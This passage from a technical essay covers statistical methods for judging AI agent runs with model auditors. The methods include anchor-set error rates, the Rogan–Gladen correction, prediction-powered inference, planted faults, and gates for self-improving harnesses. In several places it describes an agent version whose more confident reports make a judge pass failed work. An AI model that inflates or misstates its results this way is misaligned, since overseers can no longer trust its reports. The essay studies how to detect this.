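A simpler remedy is to use a small statistical classifier for the first screening instead of a language model. Advani trained one on the words in agents' closing messages. If a person could review only 10% of the customer service runs, choosing them with the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it can choose runs for review but shouldn't reject them automatically. Its performance also depends on the vocabulary of the tasks it was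 trained on. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new kind of work raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83.

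## Measuring an auditor's errors with a small trusted set

Even with these remedies, an auditor will make mistakes, and the company needs to know how many. It can find out by having an accountant reconcile some of the folders and comparing the results with the auditor's verdicts. The runs labelled this way serve as an anchor set.

Suppose the company has now collected 1,000 folders. Version A of its agent has attempted all of them, the auditor has judged every run, and the accountant has time to label 60.

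### Choosing and labelling the runs

The company could proceed as follows:

1. Finish adjusting the auditor, using other runs.
2. Draw the 60 runs at random from all 1,000, including runs that the auditor rejected.
3. Have the accountant reconcile each folder from its documents, without seeing the auditor's verdict or knowing which version produced the run.
4. Have a second accountant label some of the same runs, and write down a rule for each kind of disagreement, such as small freight surcharges.
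5. Count false passes and false fails separately.

The first step is easy to neglect. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that rewording the prompt after looking at even a few disagreements fits the judge to the labelled items. The judge's error measured on those items is then too low.

The sample has to be random because labels that are easy to get are misleading. Runs that suppliers dispute are a skewed sample, and a sample of runs the auditor passed contains no false fails. If the accountant picks the runs that look suspicious, the auditor will seem worse than it is.

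A pass or fail label for the whole run is enough to measure these errors. Labels for individual steps take more work to produce, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that they are often ambiguous and may require substantial expertise.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each version under comparison, and the accompanying software, evalstats, reports no corrected results below 15. But 30 labels may include very few failures. If the agent succeeded on 90% of its tasks, a random sample of 60 runs would include only about six failures. If the auditor passed two of those six, its false-pass rate could plausibly be from 10% to 70%.

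The company can find more failures by labelling extra runs that the auditor rejected, but it must then weight the results. For example, if the auditor passes 60% of all runs and the accountant labels 30 passed and 30 rejected ones, each passed run should count 1.5 times as much as each rejected one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with about ten successes and ten failures, then using the results to decide which kind to collect more of.

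### Reporting the two error rates

Suppose half of the 60 runs turn out to be correct.

| | Auditor passed | Auditor rejected | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 successful runs | 27 | 3 | 10% false fails | 3–26% |
| 30 failed runs | 9 | 21 | 30% false passes | 17–48% |

The intervals use the Wilson method, which Arawjo recommends for small samples of yes-or-no results. They are wide, so the company should report them alongside the rates. Quinn and colleagues report two false-pass rates, 17.3% and 11.5%, from the same 52 failed runs. The Wilson intervals for these rates, 9–30% and 5–23%, overlap heavily.

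A count of zero needs an interval too. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty and the false-alarm rate were 3.6%, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be real.

Of the 36 runs the auditor passed, 9 (25%) were wrong. That share also depends on how good the agent is, so the company shouldn't use it in place of the 30% false-pass rate.

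### Correcting the reported success rate

We assume for now that these error rates are exact. If version A succeeds on 500 of the 1,000 folders, the auditor passes 450 of the good runs and 150 of the bad ones. It therefore reports a success rate of 60%, and a quarter of its passes are wrong.

The company can work backwards from the 60%. The reported rate is $q = f + p(1-f-g)$, where $p$ is the agent's true success rate and $f$ and $g$ are the auditor's false-pass and false-fail rates. With $t = 1-g$ for the true-pass rate, the share of successful runs that the auditor passes, solving for $p$ gives the correction:

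$$p = \frac{q-f}{t-f} = \frac{0.60-0.30}{0.90-0.30} = 0.50.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges. With these error rates, the auditor overstates the success rate for agents that succeed less than 75% of the time and understates it for agents that succeed more often.

If the auditor barely separates good runs from bad, the denominator is close to zero, and a small error in any of the measured rates becomes a large error in the result.

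### Why a new version needs new error rates

Version B succeeds on only 45% of the folders but reports its work more confidently. The auditor still passes 90% of successful runs, but it now passes 50% of failed ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it passes 405 successful ones and 275 failed ones, so it reports a success rate of 68%.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 45% |
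| Rate the auditor reports | 60% | 68% |
| Corrected with version A's error rates | 50% | 63% |
| Corrected with the version's own error rates | 50% | 45% |

Even with the old correction, the worse agent scores higher. Auditing more runs wouldn't help, because a significance test can't detect the auditor's bias. With 1,000 runs of each version, chance alone would produce an 8-point gap less than 0.1% of the time, so the false lead would look convincing.

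Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma's. Its true-pass rate exceeded its false-pass rate by 38 points for Qwen but only 9 for Gemma.

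| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the mistake larger. Measuring them separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the judge was too inaccurate for the correction to give a useful answer. The comparison used single answers from two different models, so the auditor's error rates may differ less between two versions of one agent. But a change in how an agent reports its work can by itself mislead an auditor.

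Sharing a correction can be unsafe even when the measured error rates look similar. On mathematics questions, Fiedler's measurements were compatible with the judge being equally good at assessing both models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically tied. The invoice company could easily miss version B's change. With 60 labels for each version, it would expect $t-f$ to fall from 0.6 to 0.4, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.48 to +0.08, which includes zero.

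High agreement with human labels doesn't replace new measurements either. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no verdicts, a judge could have a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, conventionally "almost perfect" agreement, and still produce false findings about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance but doesn't show whether the remaining errors favour one version.

The company should therefore label new runs whenever it changes the agent's model, prompt or skills. If it changes only the auditor, it can keep the labels and have the new auditor judge the same runs, as long as nobody used those runs to adjust that auditor.

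### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the success rate without first calculating the two error rates. It starts with the auditor's pass rate on the unlabelled runs and subtracts the amount by which the auditor overstated success on the labelled ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the calculation for pass-or-fail verdicts:

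$$\hat p = \hat q_U - (\hat q_L - \hat y_L).$$

Here $\hat q_U$ and $\hat q_L$ are the auditor's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled runs, and $\hat y_L$ is the accountant's success rate on the labelled runs. For version A, the auditor passed 36 of the 60 labelled runs and the accountant found 30 successes, so the auditor overstated success by 10 points. Subtracting those 10 points from the auditor's 60% pass rate on the other 940 runs gives an estimated success rate of 50%.

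A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the auditor's verdicts count:

$$\hat p = \hat y_L + \lambda(\hat q_U - \hat q_L).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the auditor. The best $\lambda$ for version A is about 0.59. If the auditor had passed only 57% of the unlabelled runs, the original method would have given 47% and PPI++ about 48%.

All these methods estimate 50% for version A, but their precision differs. The margins below come from the formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper.

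| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| The 60 labels alone | ±13 points |
| Correction with measured error rates | ±17 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±11 points |
| PPI++ | ±10 points |

The correction is less precise here than ignoring the auditor, because it divides by $t-f$, which magnifies the uncertainty in the error rates. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it can still work when the labelled folders are easier or harder than the rest, provided the auditor's two error rates are the same in both groups. Prediction-powered inference would be biased in that case. If the labelled folders are a random sample, PPI++ is the better choice.

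Arawjo gives a formula for how much the auditor's verdicts add:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}.$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of labels, $N$ is the total number of runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the auditor's verdicts and the labels. For version A, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so the 60 labels are worth about 93. For version B, $\rho^2$ is 0.18, so they are worth about 72. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. By that standard, the auditor is barely worth running on version B because that version's reports are more confident.

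The company would therefore estimate about 50% for version A and 45% for version B, each with a margin of error of 10 points or slightly more. These estimates are enough to cast doubt on B's reported lead but not to show that A is better. To reduce the margin to 5 points for version A alone, the accountant would have to label about 280 of the 1,000 runs.

### What the method assumes

Prediction-powered inference allows the auditor to be biased, but it makes other assumptions:

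- **The labelled runs are a random sample.** If the accountant chooses each run after seeing earlier results, the standard method no longer applies. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions for such cases.
- **The labels are correct.** If the accountant makes the same mistake as the auditor, the calculation treats it as a success.
- **The labelled and unlabelled runs come from the same agent, auditor and kind of work.** Last year's labels may not describe this year's invoices.
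- **The calculation accounts for related runs.** Ten runs of one folder aren't ten independent cases. *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, a 2026 paper on auditing judges, recommends calculating uncertainty for such groups rather than for individual scores. To compare versions on the same folders, the accountant should label the same folders for both.
- **The sample is large enough to reveal errors.** If the auditor and accountant agree on all 30 labelled runs, the method treats the auditor as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding one invented false pass and one invented false fail for each version, and disclosing it.

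Even when these assumptions hold, the estimate can still be inaccurate if the auditor is very poor and labels are few. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its 95% interval excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

Arawjo gives an example of the method working under better conditions. A hypothetical student tests whether a set of writing rules improves an AI system's feedback, using simulated scores out of 25 for 60 practice sessions. The judge finds no difference because it favors longer feedback and the rules make the feedback shorter. After the student labels both versions of 15 sessions, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, close to the 1.5 built into the data. Checking the judge's agreement with the student would not have been enough to reveal the problem, because agreement was high, at 0.83 on a scale where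 1 is perfect.

### Planting known faults

When natural failures are scarce, a developer can plant faults in copies of successful runs, as Mohammadi did at the simulated refund desk. One good run can supply several labelled pairs. In the invoice task, the developer could take a run that correctly paid for 60 chairs, change the payment to cover 100, and rerun the remaining steps so that the reported totals match the new payment.

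KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, calls this labelling by degradation and defines nine kinds of damage for agent runs.

| Damage to the run | Possible invoice example |
|---|---|
| Change an argument in a tool call | The agent searches for the wrong supplier number |
| Replace a tool with another from the run | It searches the ledger instead of opening a delivery note |
| Insert a call to an invented tool | It calls an approval tool that doesn't exist |
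| Remove a required argument | It tries to open a document without naming one |
| Add a meaningless argument | It adds a colour setting to a ledger search |
| Remove an intermediate step | The credit-note check disappears |
| Change a tool's result | A delivery note shows 100 chairs instead of 60 |
| Cut the run off halfway | The agent never writes the output file |
| Repeat steps | It opens the same invoice three times |

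Each damaged run is supposed to be worse than the original, which is enough to test a judge that compares two runs but not always enough to measure false passes. An agent that opens an invoice three times may still produce a correct file, so an auditor that passes the run hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

KC reports results only for ordinary text answers, not for these nine kinds of damage. A compressed version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B compared original answers with damaged copies, such as ones with changed numbers or missing sentences. Leaving out ties, it preferred the original in 83.5% of judgements in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. When the two answers were shown in the opposite order, its verdict stayed the same for only 48% of pairs in Swahili, compared with 63–67% in the other languages. The test used only ten original answers per language, which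 is enough to show that this judge is unreliable but too few to measure the differences between languages precisely.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, plant faults in successful runs by teams of agents. They first discard any run that contains an invalid tool call or a step that strays from its goal. A model then writes a faulty version of one step, and the agents continue from there. If the agents still reach the right answer, Zhang and colleagues discard the run, because the planted fault didn't cause a failure. This check requires an answer key, but it leaves failed runs whose first error is known.

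They combined these runs with successful runs and with natural failures in which a panel of models located the decisive error. The resulting collection, AFTraj-2K, contains about 2,300 runs. A 7-billion-parameter auditor trained on it located errors better than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on this collection and on a separate benchmark.

### Planted faults may be easier to recognise

A planted fault can leave clues that a natural one doesn't. Xu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, using 163 failed runs from Zhang and colleagues' collection. They trained a simple classifier that read the words of one turn at a time, so it could not compare a claim with earlier evidence.

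| | Planted errors located | Natural errors located | All errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The overall scores are identical only because the test set contains about two planted errors for every natural one. Planted and natural errors also come from different mixes of tasks, since every coding failure was planted and most general agent failures were natural. Among the 68 general agent failures, the classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5 and could be due to chance. A larger test on general agent tasks still found useful clues in the wording of planted errors but not of natural ones.

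In another benchmark, the way errors were planted left an even clearer clue to their location. The agent's visible reasoning stopped after the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, and models trained on these runs learned to look for where it stopped. They located the error at least 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

Natural failures are also likely to include mistakes that no one thought to plant. Mohammadi's judge caught most of the planted early stops but fewer than half of the agent's own. Planted faults can reveal an auditor's blind spots, such as approving payment for 60 missing chairs, but an auditor that catches every planted fault may still have a high false-pass rate on natural failures.

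The company shouldn't use the planted false-pass rate in the correction formula. If the auditor passes 10% of planted failures but 30% of natural ones, version A's corrected success rate would be $(0.60-0.10)/(0.90-0.10)$, or 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

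## Deciding which changes to keep

With corrected success rates for versions A and B, the company still has to decide which one to run, and an improvement loop requires that kind of decision many times. The gate is the rule for accepting or rejecting each proposed edit. Another rule determines the parent, the version that the next edit will modify. If an accepted edit later proves harmful, the company can roll back to an earlier version.

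### How often a gate decides wrongly

Suppose a new version of the agent really is better, and wins each comparison with the old one 60% of the time. The gate compares them on three folders and accepts the new version if it wins at least two. The probability of that is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648,$$

so the gate rejects a real improvement about a third of the time. It also accepts 35% of edits that are equally harmful.

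| The gate accepts an edit with | Better version (wins 60%) | Useless edit (wins 50%) | Worse version (wins 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 wins out of 3 | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| At least 13 wins out of 25 | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| At least 16 wins out of 25 | 42% | 11% | 1% |

More verdicts make a simple majority vote more accurate at separating good edits from bad ones, but it still accepts half of the useless edits, which make the prompts longer and harder to maintain.

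Suppose a model proposes 100 edits, of which 20 help, 50 do nothing and 30 do harm. A rule that accepts edits that win at least two of three comparisons will accept about 49, and only 13 of those help. Requiring at least 16 wins out of 25 cuts the number accepted to about 15, of which 8 or 9 help and probably none do harm. The stricter rule needs about eight times as many comparisons and rejects more than half of the helpful edits. That may be worthwhile, because a model can propose a good edit again, while a harmful one, once accepted, affects every later run.

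The table assumes that the verdicts are independent and that the better version tends to win. If the judge is biased towards an edit, a larger sample only makes the gate more likely to accept it.

### The best of ten useless edits

Many loops measure several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose ten edits have no effect, and the company measures each one's change in success rate with a standard error of 5 points. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a standard error that small takes about 200 runs of each version. The highest of ten independent normal measurements averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will look about 7.7 points better than the original on average. In about one case in five, at least one edit will appear to gain 10 points or more.

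Choosing the edit with the highest score can still be worthwhile if the edits' true effects differ. Suppose those effects average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The winner will then look about 9 points better but actually be only about 2.4 points better.

The remedy is to run the winner again on folders that played no part in the choice, and to report only the second result. The company could use half of its folders to choose among the ten edits and the other half to test the winner. If it rejects the winner based on the second half and then tries the runner-up there, the second half becomes part of the selection too.

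### Choosing a parent and rolling back

The simplest approach is to build each new version from the latest accepted one. One wrong decision about whether to keep a change then affects every later version, so many systems keep a pool of versions to build from instead. GEPA, a method for improving prompts, records each version's score on individual validation examples, so a version that handles credit notes unusually well can remain in the pool even if its average score is lower.

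Some versions in a pool may have had very few tests, which makes their observed success rates unreliable. *DarwinX* (2026) reports that HGM, one of several such systems it reviews, uses a deliberately cautious estimate of each version's success. Suppose one version has succeeded in 3 of 3 runs and another in 40 of 50. If every success rate was equally plausible before testing, there is a 95% chance that the first version's true rate is above 47% and a 95% chance that the second's is above 69%. A cautious rule would choose the second, although its observed rate is lower.

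Small losses can also add up. According to *DarwinX*, a system called HarnessX checks every edit but still accumulates losses below its threshold. If the check tolerates a 2-point drop and each of ten edits lowers the score by 1 point, all ten will pass and the agent will be 10 points worse. Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version as well as with its parent would reveal the decline.

A harness is easy to roll back because it consists of text and code that the company can copy before each change. The tool on Pan and colleagues' project page backs up the harness before it accepts an update. SelfEvoSkill, which revises skills, restores the last accepted version after a *hurt* verdict. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system called MOSS that asks the user to approve an update and can restore the old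 version if the new one fails its health checks. A health check can catch an agent that crashes, but probably not one that pays for missing chairs. The company would learn about those payments from audits or disputes, and restoring the old harness wouldn't recover the money.

### RHO: learning from hard past tasks

Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO), the label-free loop that Pan and colleagues describe in *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, works as follows:

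1. **Choose the tasks.** A model reads the past runs, gives each task a difficulty score from 0 to 10 and describes what made it hard. RHO then picks ten tasks that are difficult and differ from one another.
2. **Run them again.** The agent attempts each task three times with the current harness.
3. **Diagnose the runs.** The agent looks for errors within each run, such as false assumptions or stopping too early, and for contradictions between the three runs.
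4. **Propose edits.** From these diagnoses, the agent writes three candidate harnesses. Each may change the instructions, skills and tools.
5. **Choose one.** The agent attempts the ten tasks with each candidate. It compares each new run with one run of the original harness on the same task, and RHO averages the preference scores. The candidate with the highest average replaces the original if its average is above zero.

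The first step uses a determinantal point process, which favours sets of items that are both highly rated and dissimilar. For two tasks with scaled difficulties $a$ and $b$ and similarity $s$, the value of the pair is

$$a^2 b^2 (1 - s^2).$$

Suppose RHO has picked the hardest invoice folder, a partial delivery with a difficulty score of 10. The next candidates are another partial delivery, with a score of 8 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first folder, and a foreign-currency invoice, with a score of 5 and a similarity of 0.2. RHO's settings scale the three scores to 1, 0.77 and 0.45. Pairing the first folder with the second partial delivery gives a value of about 0.11, and pairing it with the foreign-currency invoice gives about 0.19, so RHO picks the foreign-currency invoice. When Pan and colleagues chose tasks by difficulty alone, the tasks clustered around a few kinds of problem, and the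 resulting harness did worse than one based on randomly chosen tasks.

They tested RHO with OpenAI's Codex agent running on GPT-5.5. The success rates below come from tasks that the loop hadn't used.

| Benchmark | Original harness | Harness RHO chose | Average of the three candidates | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 59% | 78% | 79% | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 71% | 76% | 74% | 71% |
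| GAIA-2 (knowledge work) | 29% | 37% | 34% | 32% |

Three other label-free methods, which mostly stored notes or memories from past runs, gained at most 5 points. Meta-Harness, which chooses edits by their score on labelled tasks, reached 62% on SWE-Bench Pro after one round and 80% after ten. One round used 41 agent calls and RHO used 103, so RHO's lead over the one-round version doesn't show which method is better for the same number of calls. Ten rounds used 320 calls and gained only 2 points more than RHO.

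### What self-preference contributed

Choosing among the three candidate harnesses explains little of RHO's success. On SWE-Bench Pro, a random pick would have done about as well. Across the three benchmarks, the chosen harness beat the average candidate by 1.3 points. RHO avoided the worst candidate every time, but random picks would also avoid it on all three benchmarks 30% of the time.

The gate is also easy to pass. Suppose all three candidates are exactly as good as the original. RHO keeps the original only if its ten runs look better than those of every candidate. If the preferences follow the apparent quality of the runs, this happens about a quarter of the time, so RHO would replace the harness about 75% of the time without improving it. All three candidates are also compared with the same ten original runs, so one unlucky set of original runs makes all three look good.

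Most of the gain seems to come from the diagnosis. When the agent wrote its edits from the raw runs without separate diagnoses, the success rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 60%, compared with the original 59%. With the diagnoses but without the contradictions between repeated runs, it was 56%. The three full candidates had a standard deviation of 6 points, so smaller differences between variants could be due to chance, but the drop from 78% with the full method to 56% is less likely to be.

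The new harnesses recorded facts about the working environment. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent learned where to find the tools for the programming language Go, and to remove cache folders that often prevented its patches from applying. Such lessons would be useful to a company whose agent works in one environment, but they may not help elsewhere. Another new skill was an instruction to reuse a proven fix from the project's history. If that history sometimes contained the fix the task asked for, part of the gain came from finding answers rather than better engineering.

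These results come from a single round, so they don't show whether a second round would add to the gain or undo it. RHO also requires tasks that can be repeated safely. The invoice company could rerun its agent on copies of its folders, but it couldn't safely rerun a task in which the agent had already sent payments.

*Harness Pro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a multi-round successor, dropped self-preference. It found that model judges were too optimistic and often accepted flawed programs. Before the search begins, a model writes tests for each task, using the task description and a run of the original harness. The system keeps the parents among the candidates, drops any version that passes fewer tests than the original, and saves every version so that a developer can restore it.

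With GPT-5.5, the performance-focused version had a success rate 2.0 percentage points higher than RHO's, averaged over three benchmarks, and cost 26.1% less per task. The system also ran for several rounds and looked for cheaper ways of working, so the comparison doesn't show how much the generated tests helped. The tests may also miss a requirement that the task description leaves out.

### A pairwise validator at the gate

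*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps existing improvement loops and changes only their decision rules. A language model, the validator, compares the outputs of the parent and the edited version on three examples. The edit is accepted if it wins at least as many verdicts as the parent, so if all three verdicts are clear, it must win at least two.

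In the first variant, Adaptive Focus, the validator judges either the final answer alone, the answer and the reasoning, or the overall quality, including clarity and formatting. Every ten rounds, another model call looks at recent decisions and picks which of these three rubrics to use for the next ten. The rubric tends to drift towards overall quality, which could give style more influence. This variant still chooses parents by their scores on 12 to 30 labelled examples.

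The second variant, Soft Elo, removes those labels from the loop as well:

1. Every version has an Elo rating, starting at 1600, and versions with higher ratings are more likely to become parents.
2. A model edits the chosen parent.
3. The validator compares the new version with the parent and with three random members of the pool, on three examples each.
4. Each of the 12 verdicts changes the ratings of the two versions involved. The changes are larger when the agent assigned high probabilities to the words of its previous response.

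That last adjustment is questionable because it measures how sure the agent was of its own wording, not how clear the comparison was. An agent that writes wrong answers confidently would change the ratings more.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods with GEPA, using the same model as agent and validator. Their main result is that at least one of the six validator methods matched or beat GEPA in each of the 20 combinations of model and task. But if all seven methods were equally good, at least one of the six would beat GEPA in about 17 of the 20 combinations by chance.

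Across the 12 combinations that used Qwen3 models, Adaptive Focus beat GEPA 11 times and averaged 3.5 points more. It lost once, on a task called PUPA, where it scored 66.0% and GEPA scored 79.2%. Soft Elo won six times, tied once and lost five times, and averaged half a point less than GEPA. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, Soft Elo's accuracy with Qwen3-8B was 59.3%, compared with 77.0% for GEPA.

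The evidence is therefore stronger for replacing the reward at the gate than for removing labels from the loop. One possible reason is that choosing parents with labels limits the damage from a weak gate, since a bad edit can enter the pool without many later edits being built on it.

Even the Soft Elo results depend on labels, because for every method Liu and colleagues report the test score of the version that did best on the labelled validation examples. Without those examples, the invoice company could still run the Soft Elo loop, but it couldn't choose the final version in the same way and might end up with a worse one.

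### Comparing each version only with the last

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (RHI; Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer comparisons. It treats the harness as a written plan that assigns roles to several agents, gives them instructions, and specifies what information they exchange and when. The agent carries out a task with the current plan, and a language model compares the output with the previous plan's output. Another model uses the results of this comparison and earlier ones to write the next plan.

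Each step takes one run and one comparison, while comparing every pair among ten candidate harnesses would take ten runs and 45 comparisons. Making fewer comparisons gives less protection against errors. If each verdict is right 60% of the time, four in a row are all right only 13% of the time. The verdict also only informs the next revision, which starts from the current plan even if that plan lost.

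Lee and colleagues argue that comparing each version only with its neighbours ranks the versions in the same order as comparing each with every alternative, if preferences follow a standard model that, like Bradley–Terry, rules out cycles. A real judge might prefer each version to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. The company could check for this by occasionally comparing the latest version with the original.

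The test used 30 invented machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Each asked for a complete code repository, which is hard to score with one number. Agents with RHI-improved plans won more comparisons than the same models did at higher reasoning settings, and with Claude Opus 4.8 they cost up to 60% less than the most expensive setting. Lee and colleagues found that output length changed little, so the gain probably doesn't come from a preference for longer outputs.

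Two language models judged those wins, which are averages over three repetitions. A language model's preferences also guided every revision, so RHI may have been optimized partly for such judges' preferences. The experiment would be more convincing if experts had compared the repositories, or if hidden tests had checked that the code worked. RHI also improves a plan for the same task it's evaluated on, so the results don't show that the plan would help with another task. If the company uses a plan only once, the full cost of that use includes the money spent on the earlier attempts.

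### When an edit is safe to adopt

An edit that repairs past failures may also break tasks that the agent used to do well. Cai and colleagues work out how large the repairs must be to outweigh such losses. Let $Z$ be the current agent's failure rate, $L$ the contribution of the failed tasks to the overall change in expected reward, and $\bar c$ the average change on tasks the agent already handled. A folder that the agent gets wrong half the time counts half in each group. The total change is

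$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) = L + (1-Z)\,\bar c.$$

If the average size of the changes on previously successful tasks, ignoring their direction, is at most $\delta$, then

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \ge L - (1-Z)\,\delta.$$

Suppose the invoice agent fails on 25% of cases, and a new skill raises the success rate on those cases by 40 points. That adds $0.25 \times 40 = 10$ points to the overall success rate. If success rates on the other cases change by 8 points on average, they lower the overall rate by at most $0.75 \times 8 = 6$ points, so the overall success rate rises by at least 4 points.

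In practice, the company has only estimates. Cai and colleagues' Two-Gate rule requires the estimated gain on failures to reach a threshold $\tau$ and the estimated change on the other tasks to stay within $\delta$. It also subtracts the possible errors $\varepsilon_L$, $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_Z$ in the three measurements, and requires that

$$\tau - \varepsilon_L - (1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D) > 0.$$

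In the example, with $\tau = 10$ and $\delta = 8$ points, suppose the first two errors could each be as large as 3 points and the error in the failure rate as large as 5 points. The left side is then $7 - 0.80 \times 11$, or −1.8 points, and the rule rejects the skill. If all three errors could be at most 1 point, the left side is about 2.2 points and the skill passes. The skill has the same effect in both cases, so in the first case the company would reject it only because it had too little data.

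When the theory's conditions hold, the guaranteed gains add up over several updates. If each of ten updates has at most a 1% chance of breaking its guarantee, all ten guarantees hold with at least 90% probability. But the company must collect fresh reference data after each accepted update, because the old failure rate and list of successes describe the previous agent.

The rule also stops approving edits when the agent's success rate is high. Suppose the rule allows changes of 5 points on tasks the agent already handles, and measurement errors take up another 3 points. Once the success rate reaches about 92%, the largest possible gain is too small to cover the possible losses, so an agent that succeeds 95% of the time can't have any edit approved. For this case, Cai and colleagues propose measuring each candidate's losses directly instead of assuming the worst, though smaller gains can still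 require more evaluation to confirm.

A loop can also stall because nobody proposes a good edit. If 10% of proposals meet the requirements, ten independent proposals include at least one 65% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance falls to about 10%. In that case, the company should improve how it generates edits before it does more work on the gate.

The theory helps with noisy measurements but doesn't replace an answer key, because it assumes a reward that measures success and a detector that identifies failures. If the company uses an auditor's verdicts instead, the guarantee applies to the auditor's score rather than actual success. Version B could then satisfy the rule for keeping changes because its reports are more confident, even if it reconciles fewer folders correctly.

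### Improving the harness or running the agent again

The company could also spend its budget running the agent several times on each folder and picking the best result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, where each method could use five runs per task. The results are averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini without access to the tests.

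| Method | What it does with the five runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | Uses only one run | 68.2% |
| Parallel sampling | Makes five independent attempts and has the model pick one | 72.3% |
| Sequential refinement | Bases each attempt on a summary of the previous one | 69.3% |
| Harness evolution | Revises one harness for all tasks after each round | 67.4% |
| Harness scaling | Revises a separate harness for each task | 71.8% |

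Parallel sampling and harness scaling improved all three models, but harness evolution lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 75.3% to 69.7%. Harness evolution may even have had a larger total budget than parallel sampling, because the limit covered only task attempts, not diagnosing failures and rewriting the harness.

But this version of harness evolution had no gate to decide which revisions to keep. With no tests to choose by, Wang and colleagues used the last harness in the sequence, whereas in parallel sampling the model chose among five results. The experiment shows that unchecked revision can do harm, but it does not show that a loop with a preference gate like RHO's would fail.

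Their other experiments weaken the case for harness evolution, because a gate with an answer key didn't help much. When they used the official tests to guide revisions and select the best harness, its single-run success rate was 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original. In a separate experiment, they used 45 tasks to improve the harness, 10 to select a version and 34 to test it. The average success rate on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the changes.

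RHO's 5-point gain on unused Terminal-Bench 2 tasks is more favourable, but it came from a different model, starting harness and method. Pan and colleagues also didn't include resampling among the label-free methods they compared with RHO. RHO's improved harness led to longer sessions, so a fair comparison would have to count the cost of each run as well as that of finding the harness.

Other studies have mixed results. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) reports that two methods, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, ended below their starting point in half of 24 tests, by about ten points at worst. Self-Harness accepts an edit only if results improve on one of two task sets and don't decline on the other, so even checking for losses can let harmful edits through. It also used the most runs of any method without getting the best results. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*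 (2026) found no consistent advantage for elaborate search systems over simpler repeated attempts with the same number of runs. But in *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026), repeated sampling didn't consistently help either, and a collection of harnesses specialised for different kinds of task scored highest on all three benchmarks.

The choice also depends on the number of future tasks. RHO used 103 agent calls once, while running every folder five times adds four runs per folder. If the calls cost about the same, the extra runs become more expensive than RHO once there are 26 folders. Resampling is therefore cheaper for 20 folders, but for thousands of similar folders even a modest improvement to the harness could be the better choice, provided the company confirms it on new folders.

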